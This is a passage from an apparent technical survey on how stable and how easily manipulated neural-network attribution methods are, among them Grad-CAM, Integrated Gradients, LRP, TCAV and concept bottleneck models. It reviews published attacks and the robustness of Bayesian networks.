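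In another test, they rebuilt the upper part of the network so that only one photograph in the grid could affect a given class score, and placed a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Grad-CAM at the last layer highlighted both, because it gives each channel a single weight, averaged over all positions, and so doesn't distinguish the photograph that affects the score from the one that doesn't. The averaging that should make Grad-CAM less noisy also causes this error. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients assigned no attribution to the disconnected photograph.

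Averaging does not require a hidden layer, either. Rao and colleagues blurred finished input-level heatmaps and checked whether the blurred maps localised well on the same images where last-layer Grad-CAM did. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of localisation scores for grids 448 pixels wide.

| Input-level method and network | No blur | 33 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
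|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input times gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input times gradient, ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Much of the difference between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM disappears once both maps are coarse. On VGG11, the most heavily blurred version of Integrated Gradients even localised better than Grad-CAM, although it explained the whole network. Blurring did little for input times gradient on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspect this is because batch normalisation recentres the signals between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG11 also removed the benefit of blurring.

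All of these experiments measured localisation on unattacked images, so they do not show that methods are equally stable at equal depth. A uniform heatmap scores only 0.25 but never changes, while a map with a perfect score might change drastically after a tiny change to the image. The results do show that comparing Grad-CAM with an input gradient changes the formula, the layer and the resolution at once. To isolate the effect of the layer, an experimenter would have to attack one formula, such as input times gradient, at both the input and the last convolutional layer, with the same cap on pixel changes and with both maps blurred to the same resolution.

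Existing attack experiments only partly meet these conditions. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) attacked SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM maps from a single ResNet-50. Mehrpanah and colleagues also used one attack objective for several methods, each at its usual layer. On their ResNet-50 trained at the low learning rate, Grad-CAM (sensitivity 0.22) was much more stable than the plain gradient (0.61) but less stable than Integrated Gradients (0.10), so the choice of layer cannot explain the whole ranking.

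The gap between Grad-CAM and the plain gradient may also come partly from the distance measure. Once scaled to length 1, two unrelated maps with both positive and negative scores are about 1.41 apart. Grad-CAM in its original form keeps only positive values, and two unrelated positive maps are only about 0.71 apart if their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If Mehrpanah and colleagues used the original form, Grad-CAM's distance of 0.22 is about 31% of the distance between unrelated maps, and the plain gradient's 0.61 is about 43%, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw distances. Their test also compared finished heatmaps, so it does not show whether the ranking of the hidden channels changed under attack.

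## The view that hidden features open further routes to manipulation

A model's owner can change what each hidden unit computes, sometimes without changing the network's output on any input. The arguments for attributing to hidden features nonetheless take these units as given, as if they were pixels, whose content is fixed by the camera.

### The same function with different units

Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply the hidden activations by it, and let the upper part of the network undo the multiplication:

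$$f(x) = h(\varphi(x)) = \tilde h(\tilde\varphi(x)), \qquad \tilde\varphi(x) = A\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde h(z) = h(A^{-1}z).$$

The two networks compute the same function, so the gradient, input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients give the same scores at the input. At the hidden layer, the gradient changes from $\nabla h$ to $(A^{-1})^\top\nabla h$.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations $z = (1, 1)$, and the output simply copies the first, so $h(z) = z_1$. Scoring each unit by gradient times activation gives (1, 0). Now let

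$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations become (2, 1), and the upper part becomes $\tilde h(z) = z_1 - z_2$, with gradient (1, −1). The output is still 1, but the scores are now (2, −1), so the second unit, which was irrelevant before, now counts against the class. Both sets of scores are accurate, because each describes the units of its own network.

The bank in the loan example had to change its model's outputs for unrealistic applicants, so an auditor who tried enough odd inputs could have detected the change, but here no input would reveal it.

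A ReLU layer restricts the choice of $A$. If the owner keeps the same number of units and wants the two networks to agree on all inputs, the only changes generally allowed are reordering the units and multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number. Multiplying by a negative number fails because ReLU never outputs a negative value. Mixing units fails because the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs. For example, if two units receive 1 and −1, their outputs add up to 1, but a single unit that receives the sum outputs 0. The matrix in the example therefore works in a ReLU layer only if both units stay active, which might hold for all the data but not for every possible input. If there is no ReLU between two linear steps, any invertible $A$ works.

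Rescaling alone can reorder units ranked by their gradient. In the two-pixel network at the start, the hidden units scored 0.5 and 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10 raises its score to 5. Leino and colleagues' influence measure is vulnerable to this because it averages raw gradients. Gradient times activation is unaffected, since the activation shrinks by the same factor as the gradient grows. Grad-CAM and conductance are unaffected for the same reason.

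The owner can manipulate these scores by adding a unit. For example, the owner can duplicate a unit whose outgoing weight is 1 and give the two copies weights of 100 and −99. Together, the copies contribute exactly what the original did on every input, but they now look like the two most important units in the layer, with opposite effects. Exact copies are easy to spot, and adding their scores together would recover the original score, but an auditor has to think to check for them.

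### A channel that does nothing

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, used an added unit to control Grad-CAM's output. Their threat model is model manipulation, in which the adversary may alter the architecture as well as the weights. They added a 513th channel to the 512 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

In the simplest technique, the new channel's filter is all zeros and its bias is 100, so the channel equals 100 at every position of every image. Its outgoing weights are also 100. This adds the same large constant to each unit of the next layer, and the owner subtracts that constant from the unit's bias so that the network's output doesn't change. But Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's activation by its average gradient, and both are now far larger for the new channel than for any other, so the heatmap is flat for every image. A second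 technique sets the new channel to zero everywhere and then adds a fixed drawing of a smiley to it, which makes the smiley appear in every heatmap.

On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy was 71.592% before and 71.594% after either change. Viering and colleagues traced the difference to rounding errors.

A heatmap that never varies would make most auditors suspicious, so the attack also has two less obvious versions. In one, a small random network draws a different meaningless pattern for each image. In the other, the heatmap is correct unless the image contains a smiley sticker, when it highlights the sticker instead. To make Grad-CAM show these patterns, the model's owner adds a sawtooth function of the new channel, with a slope of 100, to every class score. The function never rises above 0.01, so it hardly affects the scores.

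Viering and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM. Their first two techniques leave the function unchanged, so input gradients and Integrated Gradients cannot change either. The sawtooth in the other two is steep in the pixels too, wherever the drawing network responds to them, so it should also disturb the plain input gradient. Conductance would expose the constant channel, because it multiplies by the rate at which the pixels change the unit, which is zero for that channel.

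### Fine-tuning the network until the map is wrong

Nobody needs to redesign a layer to fool a hidden-layer explanation. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, kept the architecture and continued training three ImageNet networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fooling}},$$

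where the second term rewards wrong explanations. They attacked Grad-CAM and LRP. They did not run LRP down to the pixels for the attack, but stopped it at the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and at the last block of the other two networks, so both targets were coarse maps of a late hidden layer.

Three versions of the fooling term aim only to make the map uninformative. Location fooling shifts the map's highlights towards the edges of the image. Top-$k$ and centre-of-mass fooling have the same aims as Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks. The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images on which each attack passed a threshold. Heo and colleagues set the thresholds by judging by eye when the maps seemed wrong. For instance, a centre-of-mass attack counted as successful if it moved the centre by a tenth of the image's diagonal.

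| Attack | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Hidden-layer LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-$k$ | Hidden-layer LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-$k$ | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre of mass | Hidden-layer LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

This fine-tuning lowered the networks' accuracy by between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points, a much larger change than Viering and colleagues' rounding errors. Heo and colleagues also preserved only accuracy, not the full list of class probabilities, so the fine-tuned networks might have begun to rely on different parts of the image. Heo and colleagues tested this on one fooled DenseNet121 by altering parts of its input images in the order given by the original network's heatmap. Its score fell almost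 exactly as the original network's did, whereas following the fooled heatmap's order lowered the score less than a random order did. In that network, at least, the fine-tuning had changed the explanation without changing the evidence behind the predictions.

This is one of the few studies that tested an input-level method on the same manipulated network. In a fourth attack, Heo and colleagues used composite images of an elephant and a fire engine and tried to swap the two explanations, so that the map for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine and vice versa. They trained the network to swap the hidden-layer LRP maps, then also ran LRP back to the pixels.

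| Network | Explanation swapped | LRP at the hidden layer | LRP at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Elephant | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG19 | Fire engine | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| ResNet50 | Elephant | 34.0% | 10.7% |
| ResNet50 | Fire engine | 31.5% | 24.3% |
| DenseNet121 | Either | 0% | 0% |

On VGG19, using input-level maps gave no protection. This is expected, because LRP computes pixel relevance by redistributing the relevance at the hidden layer. The input-level maps held up better on ResNet50, but the attack had not targeted them. Heo and colleagues also found it easier to manipulate a network through hidden-layer LRP than through input-level LRP. They give no figures for this, although it is the most direct comparison anyone makes between the two levels under model manipulation.

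Input-level explanations can also be manipulated. On census data, Heo and colleagues trained a network that predicted income partly from race and sex, then fine-tuned it so that input-level LRP no longer showed either. SmoothGrad was much harder to manipulate. They had to give up about 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's top five predictions) to get convincingly wrong SmoothGrad maps.

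Manipulating attributions at the input can also damage those at the hidden layer. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, used Heo and colleagues' method but applied the extra term only to the input gradient, which they pulled towards a patch in the top left corner of the image. They used ResNet-18 networks on two datasets where they knew which pixels mattered. In "Hard MNIST", a digit sits somewhere on a coloured background among smaller decoy digits. In a set of chest X-rays, a faint patch of noise marks every healthy patient, and the network relies on nothing else. The table shows the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the pixels that mattered, measured as intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match.

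| Method | Hard MNIST, normal | Hard MNIST, manipulated | X-rays, normal | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

On the digits, Grad-CAM lost 86% of its overlap even though no attack had targeted it. SmoothGrad, which explains the pixels, lost 37%. The X-ray results are uninformative about Grad-CAM because it had failed to find the noise patch even in the normal network. Bhalla and colleagues do not explain the collapse on the digits, but it could happen because the input gradient is the product $J_\varphi^\top\nabla h$, and a penalty on the product can change either factor.

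Bhalla and colleagues' own method, DiET, held up best. It searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when a uniform colour replaces the rest, and it retrains the network to tolerate the replacement. It therefore explains a new network that imitates the original, and it needs the training data. Throughout the table, part of the change may reflect differences between the networks rather than falsified explanations. The manipulated networks were as accurate as normal ones, but Bhalla and colleagues did not require them to give the same outputs for each image.

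### The pictures behind a concept

TCAV counts the images of a class that have a positive sensitivity to a concept vector, and there is more than one way to compute that vector from the example pictures. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software trains a linear support vector machine and takes the direction at right angles to its boundary, while a simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

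$$v_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i^{\text{concept}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(x_j^{\text{other}}).$$

The choice matters for the owner's freedom to rescale units. If unit $j$'s activation grows by a factor $c_j$, its gradient shrinks by the same factor. The difference of averages grows with the activations, so the two effects cancel and the TCAV score stays the same. The boundary's direction shrinks instead, and the sensitivity becomes

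$$\sum_j \frac{1}{c_j^2}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_j}\,w_j,$$

where $w$ is the original direction. With a gradient of (1, 1) and $w = (3, -2)$, the sensitivity is 3 − 2 = 1. Double the first unit's activation and it is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. If every image in the class had that gradient, the TCAV score would drop from 1 to 0, in a ReLU network whose outputs had not changed anywhere. The calculation assumes that the classifier finds the same boundary after rescaling. A support vector machine may find a somewhat different one, because its penalty on large weights depends on the scale of the activations.

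Brown and Kvinge's two attacks work by changing the average activation of the concept pictures. Moving the pictures' activations to the average of unrelated ones shrinks $v_C$ to noise, and moving them to another concept's average turns $v_C$ into that concept's vector. Brown and Kvinge allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 and took 20 steps per picture.

For the first kind of attack, they chose concepts that a network ought to use, such as stripes for zebras. The network was InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet. They took 40 pictures of stripes from a texture collection and used 1,000 random photographs to define "unrelated". They trained every concept vector 70 times with different sets of 50 random photographs, so that the result would not depend on one particular set. They reported the average sensitivity instead of the share of positive sensitivities. The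 table gives the zebra class's average sensitivity to stripes at four successive layers. The last row covers seven attacks, each aimed at a different layer.

| Pictures of stripes | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| After attack | 0.17–0.37 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.18–0.44 |

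The attack cut the TCAV score for stripes by roughly half or more, whichever layer the attacker targeted. The lowest score at mixed3a, 0.17, came from an attack on mixed3b. An attacker therefore does not need to know which layer the auditor will inspect. The attacker does not need the exact network either, since pictures altered for InceptionV1 also made stripes appear unimportant in MobileNetV2 and in a vision transformer, except at one of the transformer's blocks. When TCAV compared stripes directly with dots, the attack made dots the more important concept for zebras.

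In the second kind of attack, Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis, dumb-bells and bubbly textures so that their activations resembled those of honeycombed textures. All three concepts then scored higher for the class "honeycomb" at every layer tested. They also tried to detect the attack by generating images that match the concept vector, a check earlier researchers had recommended. Apart from odd colours, the images for the attacked vectors looked much like the originals.

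These attacks did not apply to input-level methods, because none of them uses concept pictures. The closest equivalent would be tampering with the baseline image in Integrated Gradients, but a baseline that is just a black square is easier to check than 40 concept photographs.

The contrast pictures have as much weight in the formula as the concept pictures. If the randomly chosen contrast pictures happen to be bright, the vector for stripes will also point towards "darker". *Concept activation vectors* explores the worst case by searching directly for a vector, without using pictures, that gives the sensitivities of chosen classes the wrong sign. It shows the distributions of these sensitivities moving across zero in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This is an upper limit on what tampering with the pictures could achieve, since there may be no set of pictures that produces such a vector.

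TCAV adds to the problem by counting only the signs of the sensitivities. If every image of a class has a sensitivity of 0.01, the score is 1, and a slight turn of the vector that changes them all to −0.01 lowers the score to 0. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes the same problem under ordinary sampling, where a score based on a single vector and a hard count can vary greatly between runs. The score also depends on the choice of layer. *GCAV* notes that some layers give high scores to concepts unrelated to the class, such as dots for zebras. Someone who wanted a particular answer could report whichever layer gave it, without tampering with anything.

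### Predicted concepts that change while the label does not

Concept bottleneck models prevent the owner from freely renaming or mixing the units. These networks have the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and $f$ computes the label from that list alone. Training ties each middle unit to labelled examples of its concept, so the unit for "black wing" has to respond to black wings.

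This does not prevent input attacks. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, altered images so that the predicted concepts changed while the predicted label stayed the same. In their example, the network reports severe bone spurs in an altered knee X-ray but gives the same overall grade for the disease. A doctor who trusted the predicted concept might prescribe treatment for bone spurs the patient doesn't have.

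The experiments used 500 images from each of three datasets: digits with 12 simple concepts, bird photographs with 112 concepts, and knee X-rays with 10 medical measurements. They excluded images that the network had labelled wrongly or whose concepts it had mostly got wrong. The erasure attack tries to remove one concept at a time. For the X-rays, where concepts are numbers, the attack counts as successful if it changes the value by more than 2.

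| Training and attack | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, ordinary attack that ignores concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint training, erasure attack | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then labels; erasure attack | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| With the defence, erasure attack | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Crabbé and van der Schaar found that their concept scores survived adversarial images, which seemed to favour concepts, but those images targeted the prediction. In the first two rows, an attack of that general sort on the bird data removed a chosen concept 1% of the time, while an attack aimed at the concept removed it 66% of the time. The two studies used different models and scores, so the figures do not transfer, but they show that a test can reveal very little if its attack has the wrong target.

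An attacker can also add concepts. On the bird images, the introduction attack kept 92% of an image's original concepts and added new ones equal to about a third of the original number. A combined attack, which removed some concepts and added others, left the old and new lists for a bird with only 20% of their concepts in common.

The defence is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. At each step, it alters the training image to make the predicted concepts as wrong as possible, then trains the network to get them right. In the version shown in the table, only the concept part learns during the first half of training, and the whole network learns during the second. With this defence, the combined attack left 54% of a bird's concepts in common instead of 20%, but about half the list was still wrong, which makes it a poor explanation.

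On the X-rays, the defence reduced the average change in a concept's value under the combined attack from 0.57 with joint training to 0.0019, a drop so large that it may not reflect real robustness. Adversarial training sometimes produces figures like this by making gradients useless to the attacker without making the predictions stable, and only a different kind of attack could show whether that happened here. The X-ray results also conflict with Sinha and colleagues' general conclusion that joint training leaves concepts more exposed than training them first. Joint training did leave them more exposed to erasure, but the combined attack changed the values of separately trained concepts by an average of 1.06, nearly twice the change with joint training.

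Sinha and colleagues did not test an input-level method on the same images. Unlike most other attacks here, theirs changes a predicted concept's activation, $g_j(x)$, rather than a score for how much the concept contributed to the label. If the attack erases "black wing" and the label stays the same, the label may never have depended on black wings, or other concepts may have compensated for its loss. The network's confidence in the label may also have fallen, since the attack preserves only the top label.

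Small changes to an image can greatly alter activations deep inside a network. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) compared activations before and after ordinary attacks that change the label. The similarity fell increasingly fast with depth, and in the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet the cosine similarity was close to 0.2. Activations have to change for the label to change, so this result doesn't measure how fragile explanations are. But it suggests that an attacker who can change the pixels can strongly influence late features.

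### The names people give to features

Hidden channels, unlike pixels, have to be named before a reader can interpret an attribution. If an attribution ranks channel 193 first, the reader learns nothing from it until somebody has worked out what that channel responds to. Researchers usually do this by collecting the images that activate the channel most strongly and looking for what they have in common. They name the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way.

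Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, attacked this step. They again manipulated the model, fine-tuning AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with one loss term that kept its outputs close to the original ones and another that changed the top images. Their "push-down" attack drives a channel's response to its ten most activating images towards zero. This is trivial for one channel, because switching it off loses only 0.2% accuracy. They therefore attacked every channel in a layer at once. Switching all of them off isn't an option, because the layer still has to pass on some information.

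In the fifth convolutional layer, the attack replaced nearly all the top images, usually with pictures of other things, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. The channels themselves changed much less than their top images. Nanfack and colleagues ranked a large set of images by how strongly they activated each channel, then compared the rankings before and after the attack using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The average was 0.53, which means that about 77% of image pairs kept their order. Because a channel is named from its top ten images out of more than a million, an attacker can change the name by replacing only those ten.

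The first layers were harder to attack. In these layers, $\tau$ stayed at 0.68, and the new top images looked more like the old ones. Early channels detect edges and colours that all later layers depend on, and the attacker has fewer weights below them to adjust.

In a "push-up" attack, the attacker also chooses the new images. Nanfack and colleagues used 100 pictures of goldfish and trained the network until goldfish appeared among the top ten images for many channels in the layer, filling all ten places for some. A reader would conclude that the network gives a lot of weight to goldfish.

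They also worried that the attack might just shuffle the channels, in what they call the whack-a-mole problem. Channel 12 might take over the function of channel 40, for example, and someone could find that function again by searching. When they searched the attacked network for channels that resembled the old ones, they found few that didn't already have a near-duplicate in the original network.

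The most troubling version can hide bias. Nanfack and colleagues picked 200 neurons near AlexNet's output that an automatic labelling tool had connected with people, and fine-tuned the network so that each responded similarly to men and women. The images that most strongly activated these neurons became more balanced, and for one neuron a measure of gender balance almost doubled. But the network's behaviour hardly changed. The gap between its success rates at recognising male and female baseball players fell only from 77 percentage points to 73, so an inspector who looked at the neurons would have overestimated the improvement.

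Another way to picture what a channel responds to is to start from noise and adjust the pixels until the channel responds as strongly as possible. These synthetic images stayed much the same under both the push-down and the push-up attack, and one channel still produced something like a cat although its top images were mostly goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because they never attacked the synthetic images. Brown and Kvinge had already disrupted a related technique, which generates an image for a neuron while steering the image towards a concept. After they altered the concept pictures, the generated images differed from those of a clean run about five times as much, on a standard measure of visual distance, as two clean runs differed from each other.

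None of these tests included an input-level method, and the attack on names has no real equivalent at the input. The attack also need not change the attribution scores. Channel 193 can correctly rank first both before and after the attack, and the reader will still wrongly conclude that the network was detecting goldfish.

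## How stability compares across first, hidden and output layers

If explanations based on hidden features are more stable than those based on pixels, the stability of a network's explanations should depend on the layer at which they are computed. The obvious test is to attack one network and compare its explanations at several depths. Carbone and colleagues came closest to running this test, in a paper they posted in 2021 and revised in 2022.

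### Heatmaps for three layers

Their measure, k-LRP robustness, is the top-k overlap between the LRP heatmaps of the original image $x$ and the attacked image $\tilde x$. LRP starts at a chosen layer and runs down to the pixels. Starting at the pre-softmax layer, which produces the class scores, gives ordinary input-level attributions. Starting at earlier layers gives hidden-representation heatmaps, which still score pixels, not hidden units. The experiment therefore compares three pixel maps that explain progressively longer stretches of the same network. It can test whether instability builds up with depth, but not whether attributions to hidden units are more stable than attributions to pixels.

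For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Carbone and colleagues used networks with three layers of weights. Some had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. Others had three fully connected layers, with 512 units in each hidden layer for MNIST and 1,024 for Fashion MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network. They attacked 500 test images in each experiment.

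Most of the attacks were designed to increase the training loss, which can change the prediction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by the full amount allowed, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. Each pixel could change by at most 0.2, or 0.25 in the first version of the paper. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 8 in the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues.

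Three more attacks targeted the heatmap directly: Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ and targeted attacks, and Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which imitates another image's heatmap. Each ran for 10 steps, whereas the original attacks used 300 and up to 1,500.

Carbone and colleagues computed the heatmaps with three LRP rules. Besides the epsilon rule, they used the gamma rule, which gives positive contributions slightly more weight, and the alpha-beta rule, which they set to pass on only positive contributions.

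The experiments compared ordinary networks with Bayesian ones. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights, which training turns into a posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, that gives more probability to weights that fit the data $D$. Each prediction is an average over 10, 50 or 100 networks sampled from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior accurately but slowly, while variational inference (VI) replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. The HMC networks were fully connected and the VI networks were convolutional, so any difference between them could come from the architecture as well as the inference method.

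Carbone and colleagues describe the Bayesian explanation as the average of the sampled networks' heatmaps, but their formula averages the networks' overlaps. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose an attack changes one network's scores for three pixels from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 0, 3), and another's from (2, 0, 3) to (2, 3, 0). Each network's top pixel changes, so the average top-1 overlap is 0. But the average heatmap is (2, 1.5, 1.5) both before and after the attack, so its overlap is 1.

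### Results by layer

Bayesian heatmaps kept more of their top pixels than ordinary heatmaps on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with both kinds of inference and all three LRP rules. Larger samples gave more stable heatmaps. The first version of the paper plots the overlaps for the top 10 and top 30 pixels. At the pre-softmax layer, the Bayesian overlaps were close to 1 and the ordinary ones were very low, especially for the top 10.

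With HMC, stability was similar at all three layers. With VI, the overlaps were more spread out at the middle layer than at the first or last. Carbone and colleagues suggest that changes in the early and late layers compensate for each other.

The main plots in the revised version cannot be used to rank the layers by stability, because they show how much each network's overlap exceeds that of the ordinary network at the same layer. If the ordinary and Bayesian overlaps were 0.90 and 0.95 at the first layer, and 0.40 and 0.70 at the last, the plots would show gains of 0.05 and 0.30. The last layer would look more stable, although its maps were much less stable in both networks.

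The revision also adds adversarially trained networks and uses a one-sided test of whether their overlaps are lower than those of the Bayesian networks. A nonsignificant result could therefore mean that the adversarially trained networks' overlaps are similar or higher.

Even a plot of the overlaps themselves would be hard to interpret at the first layer. Suppose LRP starts from the values $z_k = \sum_j x_j w_{jk}$ that the first layer computes before its nonlinearity, and $\epsilon$ is negligible. Then pixel $j$ receives

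$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,z_k = x_j \sum_k w_{jk}.$$

The first-layer heatmap is the image multiplied by a fixed template. An attack can change the pixel values but not the template, so the map may be stable regardless of what the network has learned. The nonlinearity complicates this slightly because units can switch on or off, but a stable first-layer map is still weak evidence of which features the network uses.

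Carbone and colleagues illustrate the benefit of averaging with the handwritten digit mentioned earlier, on which an FGSM attack changed neither network's label. After the attack, the Bayesian network's pre-softmax heatmap had an overlap of 0.68 with the original, against 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.30 expected by chance. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and no change is 1, the overlaps are 0.54 for the Bayesian network and 0.23 for the ordinary one. The first version of the paper has a more favorable example, in which the overlaps for the top 100 pixels are 0.93 for the Bayesian network and 0.58 for the ordinary one, or 0.92 and 0.52 after the same rescaling.

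Black pixels may have lowered these overlaps. LRP gives a black pixel a score of zero unless the experimenter has recentred the pixel values. A typical MNIST digit has about 150 pixels that aren't black, but the top 30% that Carbone and colleagues counted contains 235. Before the attack, about 85 places would therefore go to pixels tied at zero. The attack turns many black pixels grey, which can give them nonzero scores and change which pixels fill those places. This could reduce the overlap even if the network's gradient never changed.

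The ordinary heatmaps were fragile even when the prediction held. To measure the prediction's stability, Carbone and colleagues used softmax robustness,

$$1 - \|f(x) - f(\tilde x)\|_\infty,$$

where $f$ is here the list of class probabilities. It equals 1 when no probability changes. Ordinary networks had low heatmap overlaps even for images with a softmax robustness near 1, and images whose predictions resisted the attack did no better than the rest. In the Bayesian networks, the two kinds of robustness rose and fell together. Carbone and colleagues infer that a successful attack on a Bayesian network has to move the image along the data manifold, where the explanation ought to change.

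On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network was only slightly more stable than the ordinary one. Carbone and colleagues suspect that VI approximates a deep network's posterior poorly, but they do not confirm this. They did not try HMC there because it required too much computation.

### Errors in earlier attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues assume that Bayesian networks resist attacks on their predictions, but later work contradicts this assumption. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code behind two papers that share authors with the heatmap study: *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, by Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022). They corrected the attacks and reran them on MNIST.

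| Inference and attack | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| VI, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| VI, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues found three problems. The code applied the softmax function twice, which makes the loss look almost flat. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% for one class becomes 23% for that class and 8.5% for each of the others. The code also computed the gradient of each sampled network's loss and averaged the results, whereas the stronger attack averages the predictions first and then computes the gradient of the loss. Very large class scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images. In their own experiments, Bayesian networks were no more robust than ordinary ones.

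They did not test the heatmap study, but its definition of the attack also averages the gradients. It is unknown whether that study had the same numerical problem. If it did, its results would be seriously affected. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a gradient of zero leaves the image unchanged, and the heatmap overlap is then 1 at every layer. With a zero gradient, PGD would add only random noise, because it starts from a random point near the image. A mixture of altered and unaltered images could produce the correlation between stable predictions and stable heatmaps, because an unaltered image scores 1 on both measures.

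The direct attacks on heatmaps are better evidence because they don't use the training loss. Carbone and colleagues report that Bayesian heatmaps were more stable under these attacks too. But the attacks ran for only 10 steps, so they may have stopped well short of the worst case. A longer attack on the averaged heatmap, with a check that its gradient had not vanished, would show whether the advantage is real.

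### Why averaging might cancel the off-manifold component

Carbone and colleagues explain the stability of Bayesian heatmaps with a theorem adapted from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, which dealt with the gradient of the loss. Their version concerns the gradient of the prediction. For a point $x$ on the data manifold,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[(I-P)\,\nabla f(x, w)\big] = 0,$$

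where $P$ again projects onto the tangent space. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, unlimited data, training that has fully converged and an uninformative prior, which favours no weights over others.

The proof begins with the fact that, under these assumptions, every network in the posterior gives the correct output everywhere on the manifold, so their gradients have the same tangent component. For a network with weights $w$ and off-manifold gradient component $v$ at $x$, the extension theorem of Anders and colleagues gives a smooth function with the same outputs on the manifold and off-manifold component $-v$. An infinitely wide network can represent that function with some weights $w'$. The two sets of weights fit the data equally well and have the same prior density, so they have the same posterior density, and their off-manifold components cancel. The proof's conclusion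 is that, since every $w$ has such a partner, the off-manifold component averages to zero over the whole posterior.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose there are three equally likely networks with off-manifold components of +1, +1 and −1. Each has a partner with the opposite component, but the two positive networks share the same partner, and the average is 1/3. With continuous weights, the pairing can fail in a similar way by squeezing a large region of weights into a small one. To guarantee cancellation, the pairing must be a one-to-one map $T$ that preserves probability:

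$$p(T(w) \mid D)\,\big|\det DT(w)\big| = p(w \mid D).$$

The determinant measures how much $T$ stretches or squeezes volume near $w$. The proof shows that $w$ and $w'$ have equal density but does not address the determinant.

Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and state that weights with opposite gradients must have equal probability. They then prove the result for Gaussian priors and data that lie in a linear subspace. With such priors, an infinitely wide network behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its average prediction after training on points $x_i$ is

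$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

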